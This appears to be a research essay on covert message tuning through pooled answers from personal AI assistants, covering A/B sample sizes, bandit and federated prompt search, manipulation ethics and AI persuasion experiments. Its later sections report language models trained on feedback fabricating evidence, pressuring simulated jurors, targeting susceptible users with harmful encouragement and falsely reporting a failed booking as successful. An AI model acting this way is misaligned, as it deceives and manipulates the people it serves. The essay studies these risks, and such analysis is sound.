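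Park and colleagues' results suggest that personal data can reduce the shared bias. With only demographic details, their simulations' average answers were off by 0.31 standard deviations. Interviews and surveys reduced this to 0.16. By Peng and colleagues' rough calculation, the pooled answers would then be worth those of about forty real people instead of about ten, which is still very few for a pool of a million assistants.

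Park and colleagues also simulated five experiments. In one, the real effect was close to zero (0.04 standard deviations). Simulations based on demographic details showed a significant positive effect, and those based on surveys showed a significant negative one. Only the simulations that included interviews correctly showed no significant effect. The one-point gap between wordings A and B is even smaller, about 0.02 standard deviations, so simulations could easily favor the wrong wording. A single experiment is not enough to show that including interviews reliably prevents such errors.

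A field experiment could show whether the memory in real assistants overcomes the shared bias. Researchers would recruit people who had used an assistant for months and show those assistants many pairs of messages, once with memory on and once with it off. They would then show the messages to the users at random and record their reactions. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) took a similar first step by having people paste 13 questions into their own ChatGPT accounts.

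Researchers would most need to compare how far each set of pooled answers was from the users' real reactions. Giving each assistant another user's memory would test whether it can tell people apart, but would barely change the pooled result, because the pool would still contain the same memories. If memory overcomes the bias, the pooled error should keep falling as researchers add assistants, long after it has leveled off for assistants without memory. If both level off at the same point, the third party could learn as much about the public by questioning one generic model.

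## How answers from many devices are combined to improve a message

If assistants' answers match their users' reactions closely enough to be worth pooling, the number of answers a third party needs depends mainly on how small a difference it wants to detect.

### How many answers a comparison takes

In the running example, 50% of people would respond favorably to wording A and 51% to wording B. With 100 answers about each wording, chance typically shifts the measured difference by about seven percentage points, which hides the one-point gap.

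Statisticians usually plan a comparison around two standards. If the wordings are equally good, the test should report a difference no more than 5% of the time (the 5% significance level). If they really differ by the expected amount, the test should detect this 80% of the time (80% power). Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the usual formula for comparing two shares:

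n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here n is the number of answers per wording, p is the average of the two shares, and d is the difference between them. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. When p is close to one half, the formula simplifies to

n ≈ 3.92 / d²

Detecting a one-point gap between two wordings (d = 0.01) takes about 39,000 answers per wording (n), or 78,000 in total. Telling 40% from 50% takes only 389 per group, according to *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge. Halving the difference quadruples the number of answers needed, as *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) points out, so a half-point gap would take about 157,000 per wording.

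These standards suit a researcher who wants to avoid reporting a false finding. A campaign that has to send one of the two wordings anyway can choose the one with more yeses, and it will often be right with far fewer answers.

| Answers per wording | Chance of choosing B, the better wording |
|---|---|
| 100 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 92% |
| 39,000 | 99.7% |

These figures assume that the only errors are random and independent. Noise added for privacy would raise these figures, and collecting more answers would not remove a bias that all the assistants share.

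### One question per assistant

The third party can get its 78,000 answers by asking 78,000 assistants one question each. A random half receives wording A and the other half receives wording B, so no assistant has to see both.

Asking many assistants once also works better than asking a few repeatedly, because answers from the same source tend to resemble each other. In a website example from Zhou and colleagues, each group would need 1,440 visits if every visit were independent, but needs almost 4,000 once they account for the similarity between one person's visits. They also describe a real experiment that would have run for one week under the simple formula and four weeks under the corrected one.

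The aggregator therefore has a statistical reason to ask each assistant as little as possible, even if it isn't trying to hide. A user who checked the assistant's records would find one question about one message, with no sign that anyone was comparing two wordings.

### From comparing messages to improving them

A single comparison shows which of two wordings is better. To improve a message further, the third party has to test more wordings and use each result to decide what to test next.

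News sites already do this with headlines. According to *LOLA* (2024), the website Upworthy used to show each candidate headline to a fixed share of readers, then give the winner to everyone else. The drawback of this method, called an A/B test, is that many readers see the weaker headlines until the test ends. Some companies, including The New York Times and Yahoo, instead use bandit methods, which move readers toward the better headline while the test is still running. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler must divide coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. *LOLA* starts with a language model's predictions of how often people will click on each headline, then corrects them with real clicks.

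One common bandit rule gives each option a bonus for uncertainty and then tries the option with the highest total:

estimated score + ν × uncertainty

The number ν (the Greek letter nu) sets how much the method favors options whose scores are uncertain. Suppose wording A has an estimated score of 50% after 10,000 answers, with an uncertainty of half a point, while a new wording C has 48% after 100 answers, with an uncertainty of five points. If ν is 1, A's total is 50.5 and C's is 53, so the next questions go to C. C's uncertainty shrinks as answers arrive, and if C is worse, its total falls below A's and the method returns to A.

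*FedPOB* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to let several agents search together for a better prompt for a language model. Each agent tests prompts and uploads running totals but keeps its list of prompts and scores private. The server adds up the totals and sends back the result. A simple model then uses the combined totals to predict how well an untested prompt will do, based on its resemblance to tested ones, so the agents don't have to test every prompt. A persuader could likewise need fewer answers if similar wordings have similar effects.

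In a second version, the agents learn only which of two prompts did better. The researchers simulated these preferences and made them so weak that a prompt with an accuracy ten percentage points higher won a comparison only about 52.5% of the time. The method found prompts with an average score of 0.800 when one agent worked alone and 0.848 when ten agents pooled what they had learned. Unlike persuasion, the tasks, such as finding synonyms and sorting words, have correct answers. But the experiment shows that pooled one-bit signals can guide a search even when each is close to chance.

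### A benign version on people's own devices

Apple runs a similar loop on personal data to improve how its models summarize and write email. It generates artificial messages, such as an invitation to play tennis, and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as topic, language and length. It sends the embeddings to a small number of devices. Each device compares them with a sample of its user's recent emails and picks the closest match. Apple receives only a noisy signal of each choice and combines these signals to learn which messages devices picked most often. If devices often pick the tennis invitation, Apple can write a variant about soccer and include it in the next round.

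Only devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics take part, and the emails never leave those devices. Apple wants the messages to resemble what people write, not to change what they do. But if each device instead picked the message its user would be most likely to act on, the same counting and rewriting would produce a more persuasive message, and Apple's protections for individual emails would still hold.

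### Searching with scores alone

Engineers usually improve a model by computing gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the result. This requires access to the weights, which an outsider who queries someone else's assistant doesn't have. Black-box search needs only the score that each attempt receives. *ExecTune* (2026) surveys several ways to improve prompts with black-box search. Some make random changes and keep the ones that help, much as evolution does, while others have a language model criticize and rewrite the prompt.

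The best-known federated example is Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *FedBPT*, short for federated black-box prompt tuning. *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models* (2025) calls it an early exploration of the idea. Its prompt is a set of 500 numbers that a fixed formula expands into input for the model. To find good numbers, each device draws candidates around a current best guess:

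candidate = m + σ × N(0, C)

Here m is the current guess, σ is the step size, and N(0, C) is random variation shaped by C, which records which directions have worked. The device scores every candidate on its own data, moves m toward the best ones, adjusts σ and C, and repeats. It then uploads these settings with its final score. The server treats the devices' results as candidates in its own search and moves toward the ones that scored best.

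Sun and colleagues tested this by splitting 40 labeled examples per category among ten simulated devices. The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa, a language model with 356 million parameters, when the examples were split unevenly.

| Method | Movie reviews | News topics | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by hand | 83.6% | 75.8% | 88.4% |
| Black-box search, plain averaging | 84.2% | 76.5% | 89.7% |
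| FedBPT | 86.5% | 81.0% | 90.8% |
| Best gradient-based method | 87.2% | 86.1% | 91.6% |

FedBPT came within a point of the best gradient-based method on both kinds of review but fell five points short on news. It reduced the data each device sent per round from 120 megabytes to 4 kilobytes. With Llama 2, a model about twenty times larger, it beat the handwritten prompts by more than 11 points on all three tests and still searched over only 500 numbers.

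The weak results of plain averaging show that answers need to be combined carefully. In one test, the researchers gave a device news articles almost all from one category. The device found a prompt that made the model put every article in that category, which scored well there but would have been useless elsewhere. A persuader that collected the best wording from each assistant could have the same problem, because wording that suits one user may put off the rest. It would need to know how the same wording does with many users.

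FedBPT differs considerably from the persuasion scenario. Its devices cooperated, tried 40 candidates per round and scored them against correct labels, whereas a persuader would have only the assistants' predictions. A website also sends words rather than 500 numbers, as in FedBPT, though later methods such as FedDTPT search over words directly. In both cases, however, a party with no access to a model's weights can use the scores it gets back to steer a search.

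### Why later improvements cost more

Suppose the third party keeps the better of two wordings, tests it against a new variant, and repeats the process. If each of ten rounds added one percentage point, favorable responses would rise from 50% to 60%. At 78,000 answers per round, this would take 780,000 assistants answering once, or 100,000 assistants answering about eight questions each. Testing variants that were no better would require more answers.

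The gains would probably also shrink, since a good message leaves less room for improvement. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many answers, so the last few points of improvement could require more answers than all the earlier ones combined. Bandit methods and models that learn from similar wordings reduce the number of answers needed, but they don't remove the random error in each answer.

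Testing many wordings at once also tends to make the top scorer look better than it is. If twenty equally good wordings receive 5,000 answers each, the top one will appear about 1.3 points better than average through luck alone. Retesting it with new answers would reveal this, but not whether all the assistants overrate it. A search that keeps whatever scores highest will tend to find wordings that they all overrate.

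### Whose goals the pooling serves

Prompts are only one of the things that agents can improve together. Federated Agent Optimization, the framework that Yang and colleagues proposed in October 2026, covers everything an agent might learn from experience. In each round, a client sends the coordinator a "typed update" with five separate parts, any of which may be empty:

- the policy, which determines how the agent acts, as model weights or prompts
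- memory, such as lessons from past successes and failures
- knowledge about how to use tools
- ways of judging whether a task went well
- structured knowledge, such as business rules and step-by-step skills

Only these parts may leave the client, and each can be a list of numbers, a text, or a structure such as a graph or set of rules. In the paper's example, several banks use agents to check customers' identities. One bank's agent finds that checks fail when a document and a registry spell a foreign name differently, and it shares the advice to standardize the spelling first. The other banks benefit without seeing any customer's record.

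Such text can disclose more than a change to a model's weights does. Reconstructing private data from weights is possible but takes work, while a written lesson may quote a customer's record word for word, and any recipient can read it. Text is also much smaller. The framework paper reports about 76 megabytes per round for one set of weight updates and 0.1 to 0.3 megabytes for a full run of shared skills, so the size of an upload is a poor guide to how much it reveals. None of the methods reviewed in the paper that share text or rules had a formal privacy guarantee, though two were tested by trying to reconstruct private data from their uploads.

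The framework also includes an option that reveals much less. The coordinator proposes several ways of judging an agent's work, and each client scores them against its own private outcomes and sends back only the scores. The coordinator keeps the proposal with the highest total. Yang and colleagues recommend this option because it leaks little and requires sending little data. But if the proposals were different wordings of a message, the scores would also be all a persuader needed to choose among them.

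The main difference lies in what the parties are trying to maximize. Leaving aside the costs of leakage and communication, the two goals are:

Federated Agent Optimization: maximize (1/K) Σ Uₖ(Aₖ)

Third party: maximize (1/K) Σ sₖ(m)

K is the number of clients or assistants. Uₖ(Aₖ) is how well client k's improved agent performs on that client's own tasks, by its own standards. The framework measures each client separately because their tasks and standards differ, and a shared improvement that helps most banks could make one bank's agent worse. In the second line, sₖ(m) is the signal that assistant k returns about message m. This signal doesn't include the user's interests. If a fundraising letter persuades someone to give money they need for rent, the sum rises by as much as it would for any other donation.

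Clients in the framework can also protect themselves by trying shared items one at a time on their own test tasks and keeping only those that clearly help. A person who receives a finely tuned leaflet has no comparable way to test it and reject its effect.

### An advertising model trained in visitors' browsers

A publisher can already use this kind of pooling to increase its own revenue. In *AdFL*, Alemari, Sen and Borcea (2026) built a system that trains an advertising model in the browsers of a website's visitors. When someone opens a page, the site's scripts record details of the page, the visit and each ad, including whether the ad was on screen long enough to count as seen. The browser trains a small model on these records and uploads its weights, and the publisher's server averages the weights from many browsers. The combined model then predicts which ads a visitor will see, so that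 the site can replace the others sooner. Visitors install nothing, and the training library needs no permission to run.

The researchers tested the model on data from a real website with about 40,000 visitors a day. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the chance that it ranks an ad a visitor saw above one the visitor did not see. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

With the 50 users who had the most data, the model reached 87.4% accuracy, compared with 89.2% for a model trained on the same data in one place. The best result was 92.6%. Accuracy fell to 80.8% with 500 users because the additional users had less data each. Adding noise for privacy reduced the 50-user result by seven to nine points. In the researchers' speed test, 15 rounds of training in the browser took about six seconds on a desktop computer and seven on a phone. The experiments did not measure whether the system increased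 revenue, and predicting that an ad will be on screen is much easier than predicting that it will change someone's mind. However, the researchers say the same system could also learn from clicks and attention.

AdFL assumes that the publisher is honest but curious, so it considers the threat that the publisher might use a visitor's upload to learn about that visitor. It doesn't count the publisher's use of the combined model to earn more from its visitors as a threat, because that is the system's purpose. Alemari and colleagues also assume that every visitor has declined to share data. They present this as a strength, since the raw data stay in the browser, but people who refused tracking would still help train the model that decides which ads they see.

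## Covert persuasion and how much tuning adds to it

Tuning a message is not deceptive in itself. Charities, shops and campaigns all test different wordings, and recipients usually know that the sender wants something from them. Whether tuning through people's assistants would be worse depends on what those people know about it and how much more persuasive it makes the message.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

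*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that manipulation differs from other kinds of influence because it is hidden. Persuasion offers reasons or incentives that a person can weigh, and coercion leaves only one acceptable option, but in both cases the person knows what is happening. A manipulator influences a decision without the person's awareness, or undermines the assumptions that would normally let the person notice. This sense of "persuasion" is narrower than the one in "persuasion tuning", which covers changing someone's mind by any means.

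Susser and colleagues illustrate the difference with someone who loves martinis but agrees that they shouldn't drink. Friends who put the finest martinis in front of this person are tempting them but not manipulating them, because the person can see what the friends are doing. Other friends, who want the person to stay sober, post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person is likely to come across them. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, even though the person ends up doing what they already thought best. A good outcome therefore doesn't automatically make hidden influence acceptable, though it may sometimes justify it.

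Some philosophers think manipulation can be open, as in a blatant guilt trip. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who recognizes a guilt trip can weigh it like any other consideration. In their view, a person who gives in either could not resist, which is coercion, or acted on a bad reason. People who have knowingly given in to a guilt trip may not be convinced, but the dispute is about open pressure and matters little for messages tuned in secret.

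The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised the more practical question of how much a persuader has to disclose. A government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packs doesn't explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that it doesn't need to, because people can roughly guess why the warnings are there and how they work. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warnings, hoping that smokers would drink instead, that guess would be wrong and the public would rightly feel manipulated.

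Covert persuasion can mean deliberately trying to change what people believe or do when the test, the persuader or the purpose is hidden, and people's reasonable guesses about what is hidden would be wrong.

The test is hidden if people don't know that someone chose the message by measuring their reactions or having their assistants predict them. In the example of the bribed officials, the public knows who issued the warnings, but the purpose is hidden.

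A hidden persuader can work through real people. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes campaign apps that send supporters AI-written posts, each in the supporter's own style, to publish on their own accounts. Readers can't see that one organizer directed them all. The organizer can also use the posts that get the most engagement to improve the next ones. LogiVote, a product that writes such posts, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

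### Five hard cases

| Case | Test | Persuader | Purpose | Covert persuasion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop tests two advertisements on its visitors | Unannounced but expected | Known | Known | Usually not |
| A pollster asks people for their opinions | Known | None yet | Sometimes unclear | No |
| A health agency chooses between two vaccination messages | Often unannounced | Known | Known | Usually not |
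| Facebook alters what users see to study their emotions | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Covert influence, but hardly persuasion |
| An assistant answers probes that its user never sees | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Not until someone uses the answers to persuade |

The shop's visitors don't know that other people see a different advertisement, but they can guess that shops prefer advertisements that sell. An A/B test becomes more troubling when it leads to something people wouldn't expect. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document that described how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt insecure. Facebook denied offering this. Susser and colleagues consider the practice clearly manipulative if it took place, since few teenagers would know why they were seeing a particular advertisement at that moment.

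A third party could use assistants to choose its slogans, much as a campaign can use an opinion poll. But people who answer a poll know that someone is asking, and they can refuse, lie or hang up.

The health agency puts its name on the leaflet, and everyone understands that it wants them to get vaccinated. This openness matters because good intentions alone don't settle the case, as the friends who posted the articles show. If the agency chose the wording by secretly questioning people's assistants, the leaflet would still be honest about its source and purpose, but the test would be covert. The agency might argue that the lives saved justified the test. On Susser and colleagues' account, the hidden influence would still be a harm that the agency had to weigh against the benefit.

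In a 2012 experiment published in 2014, Facebook altered what it showed more than 689,000 users, without their knowledge, to find out whether this affected their emotions. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation includes hidden influence on emotions, but "persuasion" fits poorly because nobody was trying to change the users' views or sell them anything. If Facebook had then used the results to choose posts that made people more receptive to an advertiser, the experiment would have been the first step in covert persuasion.

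An assistant that agrees to answer probes is in a similar position. Its agreement doesn't inform the user, and nobody has tried to change the user's mind yet. But the user has good reason to assume that an assistant with access to their messages works for them. A user who later received the tuned leaflet would probably think the sender had guessed what would appeal to people, not knowing that the sender had asked the user's own assistant.

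To someone in another city who has no assistant, the same leaflet would look like any other that a campaign had polished using a poll. Hiding the test mainly wrongs the people whose assistants answered, while hiding who is behind the message or what it is for wrongs the people who receive it. A campaign could therefore put its name and aims on every leaflet and still have acted covertly toward the people whose assistants it tested.

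### What a reward model added

The best evidence on how much tuning adds comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. The experiments covered 707 issues and involved 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations.

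Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which averaged nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A two-point rise is therefore a shift in average agreement and doesn't mean two people in a hundred changed sides.

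To tune the models, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to create a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will persuade the participant. In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest. The persuading model's weights did not change.

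| Change | Effect without it, in points | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open-source models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Reward model, frontier models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Personal information about the listener | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |

The reward model made the open-source models about a third more persuasive. The persuasive effect of an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama, small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. A persuader with good feedback data might therefore not need the most advanced models.

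The frontier models, commercial systems such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, gained much less. The reward model made no difference to them in the second experiment and added 0.8 points in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. The gains could be larger if the reward model could also choose between different persuasion strategies, since it only compared replies written under the same instructions. The experiments ended in May 2025, so they don't cover the models people use now.

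Tuning also made the models less accurate. The reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by the open-source models by 2.2 percentage points. The instruction to use facts reduced accuracy more in some models. Under this instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. When the researchers combined the most persuasive conditions, the models moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, but 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

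False claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The more persuasive models made more claims of every kind, and accuracy seems to have fallen as a side effect. This is only mildly reassuring, because a persuader who cares only about the result would have no reason to check the extra claims.

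Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment, reported in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, in which 835 Americans read AI-written texts or a neutral text on ten issues. The researchers started with a small Llama model that training on conspiracy websites had made willing to write persuasive text on request. Fine-tuning it on persuasive arguments increased its effect by 0.30 standard deviations, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues had found no clear gain from fine-tuning on persuasive conversations. Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added only 0.03 standard deviations.

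With about 167 people per group, Dalmiere and colleagues could easily have missed a gain of 0.1 or even 0.2 standard deviations from this last step. They also trained the model itself, while Hackenburg and colleagues used feedback to select among a model's replies. Still, the two studies disagree enough that we shouldn't assume a persuader with plenty of feedback would benefit from it.

### Pooled feedback and personal profiles

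Public worry about political persuasion has centered on individual profiles since the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The political consultancy said it used Facebook data to target voters' "inner demons". Susser and colleagues likewise think manipulation becomes more worrying the more closely it targets a person's weaknesses, though they think untargeted influence can be manipulative too.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of using personal information. They put the participant's initial rating and reasons into the prompt, fine-tuned models on conversations that included such details, and gave similar information to the reward model. The later methods also used age, gender, education, party and other characteristics. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

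Personalization can help only if different messages work on different people. Suppose wording A moves half of an audience by 8 points and wording B moves them by 4, while the other half moves by 4 after A and 8 after B. Each wording then moves the whole audience by 6 points on average, but giving each person the more effective one moves everyone by 8. If instead A moves everyone by 5 points and B moves everyone by 6, a profile adds nothing, and the persuader only needs to know that B works better. The small gain from personalization suggests that political arguments are closer to the second case.

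This would favor pooled feedback. A persuader could use many people's reactions to learn what works on most of them, then send the same message to strangers. If assistants supplied the feedback, personal data would help each one predict its user's reaction, but the finished message would contain none of that data, and the sender would need no profile of the recipient.

However, the comparison is clear only for the open-source models. For the frontier models, the reward model added 0.63 points, which is within the margin of error for personalization (0.22 to 0.64). The profiles also contained much less information than an assistant would have after reading years of someone's messages. Dalmiere and colleagues cite an experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponent, had 81% higher odds of persuading them than a human without that information. But that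 comparison changed both the persuader and the information, so personalization may account for only part of the difference.

The feedback in Hackenburg and colleagues' study also differed from what assistants could supply, because it came from people who had read a consent form, stated their views before and after the conversation, and received an explanation at the end. The study therefore shows how useful pooled reactions can be when they come from real people. Assistants would supply only predictions of such reactions, with the shared errors described earlier.

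A third party in this scenario could collect enough data to train such a reward model. The model needed 56,283 conversations, while a single reliable comparison between wordings A and B takes about 78,000 answers. The two figures aren't equivalent, because conversations contain far more information than yes-or-no answers. But a reward model can score untested wordings, so a third party that had trained one could keep improving its messages without sending more probes.

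### Training on belief change alone

A persuader who only chooses among a model's replies is limited to what the model would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning can move the model much further from its original behavior. In this method, the model tries many approaches, and training strengthens the ones that earn the most reward.

In October 2026, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used it to train two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family as prosecutors. They took trials from the Old Bailey records that Cheng and colleagues had also used. In each trial, the prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger Qwen model. After each turn, the juror reported its probability of convicting. Leaving aside a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

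final probability − initial probability

The reward did not depend on how the prosecutor achieved the change. When a juror started at a probability of 0.1, the smaller prosecutor raised it by 0.86 on average after 100 training steps, up from 0.49 before training. The number of misaligned strategies per trial, such as misrepresenting evidence or pressuring the juror, rose by more than 25%. Fabricated claims increased more than fourfold, and with skeptical jurors they rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also fabricated more claims when the researchers had them persuade buyers to view a house or patients to change their diet, tasks the models had not trained on.

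Logical argument, an honest method, was among the strategies associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. But false information, misrepresentation and pressure were among the strategies most strongly associated with success, and the reward gave the models no reason to avoid them. Not all the fabrications were deliberate. As training went on, the models became worse at recognizing invented claims, even when the researchers asked about them outside the trial.

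Wei and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for each misaligned strategy. Over 200 steps, this reduced such strategies by more than half, though it worked better against pressure than against falsehoods. It also limited the gain in persuasiveness to about a quarter, far less than training on belief change alone, so a persuader that wanted only the largest effect would have a reason to leave the penalty out.

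People probably would not respond as the juror did. In the experiments on simulated listeners described earlier, Moore and colleagues found that language models often changed their beliefs after mere repetition. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors learned phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief", which seem better suited to a language model than to a human jury. The same Qwen model played the juror and identified the misaligned strategies, so its blind spots could have affected both measurements. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent information, it did not persuade people any better.

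Tuning messages to persuade assistants may make them less accurate even if it doesn't make them more persuasive to people. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model learned from people and still made the open-source models slightly less accurate. A third party that tuned messages on assistants would be closer to Wei and colleagues' setup, where the listeners were also language models. It could end up with leaflets full of invented facts that convince assistants but not their users, and people would still read the false claims.

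### Singling out susceptible users

A model trained on average feedback can also learn to treat people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, the users asked a therapist chatbot about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. Some users gave higher ratings when the chatbot encouraged them, while the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot was not told which users were which, but a short description of each user hinted at whether they were easily led or independent.

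Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving properly with everyone else. In another setting, it learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and rated the response higher. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

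An average can hide this kind of harm. If a new version of a chatbot moves 2% of its users by 20 points and has no effect on the rest, the average rises by 0.4 points, about as much as personalization added in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. An aggregator that saw only the average could not distinguish this from a small, even improvement, and would keep the new version either way.

Pooled tuning and targeting can therefore go together. A leaflet has the same words for every reader, so its sender can target people only by choosing who receives it, but a chatbot can respond to hints in what a person says. If training rewards a higher average score across users, the chatbot may learn to target people even if nobody planned it.

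Williams and colleagues used language models to simulate the users, and made the two groups much easier to tell apart than they would be among real people. They acknowledge that the simulated feedback isn't representative of real users. Their argument requires only that a small minority of users reward harmful behavior in some situations, which is easy to believe. It is less certain how well a chatbot would recognize those users from ordinary conversation.

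### Testing messages at scale

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect tuning to become continuous. They describe swarms of AI agents that run thousands of social media accounts, remember past conversations and coordinate toward a goal. They write that with enough signals from users and platforms, such swarms "may run millions of micro-A/B tests" and spread the winning versions faster than any human team could.

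For comparison, Schroeder and colleagues point to the accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016. One percent of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues note that the agency also aimed to spread distrust, which measures of opinions and turnout could miss. They see the operation as an example of how cost and slow iteration limit human teams, and argue that AI could remove those limits.

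Even with faster software, a swarm would need a lot of data. At 78,000 answers per comparison, a million tests of one-point differences would take 78 billion answers. The swarm could use only 1,000 answers per wording and choose the better wording about two thirds of the time, but a million tests would still take two billion answers. It would do better to look for large differences, or to train a reward model that generalizes from one test to the next.

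On social media, every answer also requires someone to see a post and react to it. Personal models could answer without anyone seeing a post, so if their predictions were good enough, they could supply the signals that a swarm lacks. Schroeder and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and they present their account as a projection that depends on how platforms and governments respond.

### From surveys to real campaigns

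Survey experiments probably overstate what tuned messages would achieve in practice. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants and asked for their opinions again right after the conversation. When the researchers contacted some participants a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Opinions about candidates may also be harder to move than opinions about policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, much less than the typical effect on policy issues in the British study.

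Hackenburg and colleagues reply that even if the absolute effects shrink, the relative effects of different methods are likely to hold. Suppose they do, and an untuned message wins over 10,000 of a million recipients. Tuning would then win over roughly another 3,200 people at the 32% gain seen in the open-source models, or 600 at the 6% gain seen in the frontier models. Either number could decide a very close vote but would not change most elections.

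This calculation assumes that results from conversations also apply to written messages. The experiments included 200-word messages, which moved people by 6 to 7 points, about two thirds as much as a conversation with the same model. But the researchers did not use the reward model to tune these messages, and a slogan or leaflet contains much less information than a conversation in which an AI can answer objections.

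People also have limited attention for politics. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important constraint, since it is unclear how many people would choose to have a long, fact-filled political discussion with an AI outside a paid survey. A persuader could partly avoid this limit by placing its message where people are already reading or asking questions. For example, a travel service doesn't need to start a conversation about a hotel if the user's assistant has already asked for a description.

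Competition may also cancel out some of the effect, because neither of two campaigns gains much of an advantage if both tune their messages equally well. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that the contest would be equal. In their view, platforms reward outrage and fear, and honest campaigns would refuse to use the deception and impersonation that make malicious swarms effective. Many messages, such as a shop's misleading offer or a campaign about an obscure local vote, also face no organized opposition. Even where rivals cancel out each other's influence on the result of a vote, voters could hear more false claims from both sides.

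## What pooled answers reveal about a population

The employer in the earlier example wanted to know what share of a town's workers would accept a pay cut. If the workers' assistants put the figure at 30%, the employer knows how much resistance to expect and can act on that without messaging anyone.

### Membership, attribute and distribution inference

An outsider might use membership inference to find out whether a particular worker's assistant answered the employer, or attribute inference to find out whether that worker would accept the cut. Distribution inference estimates the share of all the town's workers who would accept it, including those whose assistants never answered.

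In *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, Suri and Evans (2021) define distribution inference with a game between a trainer and an adversary. In one example, the adversary wants to know whether the emails used to train a company's spam filter are unusually negative in tone, because near the end of a financial quarter a negative tone could mean the company is doing badly. The adversary considers two candidate populations, one with 50% negative emails and one with 80%.

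1. The trainer picks one of the two populations at random.
2. The trainer draws a dataset from it.
3. The trainer trains a model on the dataset.
4. The adversary gets access to the model.
5. The adversary guesses which population the trainer picked.

The adversary's success, called its advantage, is

| P(guesses 80% when it is 80%) − P(guesses 80% when it is 50%) |

Blind guessing gives an advantage of 0. An adversary that is right 75% of the time in both cases has an advantage of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

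In a membership game, an attacker tries to determine whether one particular email was in the dataset. Differential privacy limits the attacker's success because it bounds the influence of any one person's data, but it leaves facts about the whole population exposed.

The game doesn't establish which inferences are wrong to make. Suri and Evans acknowledge that these attacks are hard to distinguish from the ordinary purpose of statistical models, which is to learn about populations. One possible test is whether the fact is necessary for the model's task. A spam filter has to learn what spam looks like, but it doesn't have to reveal the mood of the company's staff.

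### Asking assistants directly

The simplest way to learn about a population is to ask each assistant a yes-or-no question and average the answers. With 1,000 accurate answers from a random sample of the population, the average will typically miss the true share by about 1.6 percentage points.

Real assistants would probably do worse, because their owners may be younger or richer than their neighbors, and the assistants' predictions share the biases described earlier. Reports of facts, such as whether the user went to a union meeting last month, avoid those biases.

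### Reading a population out of a model

A third party that can't question the assistants may still be able to use a model trained on their users' data, such as a shared keyboard model. It can then try to infer facts about the population from that model.

The attacker collects data similar to the target model's training data, perhaps from public sources, and assembles training sets that differ in the share it wants to learn. For example, some might contain 20% women and others 50%. It trains many models on these sets, gives them all the same inputs and records how the two groups of models differ in their answers. It then gives those inputs to the target model and checks which group the target resembles. An attacker that has the target's weights can compare weights instead of answers. This is realistic in federated learning, where every participating phone receives the model.

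To measure how much an attack reveals, Suri and Evans calculate how many records the attacker would have had to see to do equally well. When the attacker estimates a share, the number is

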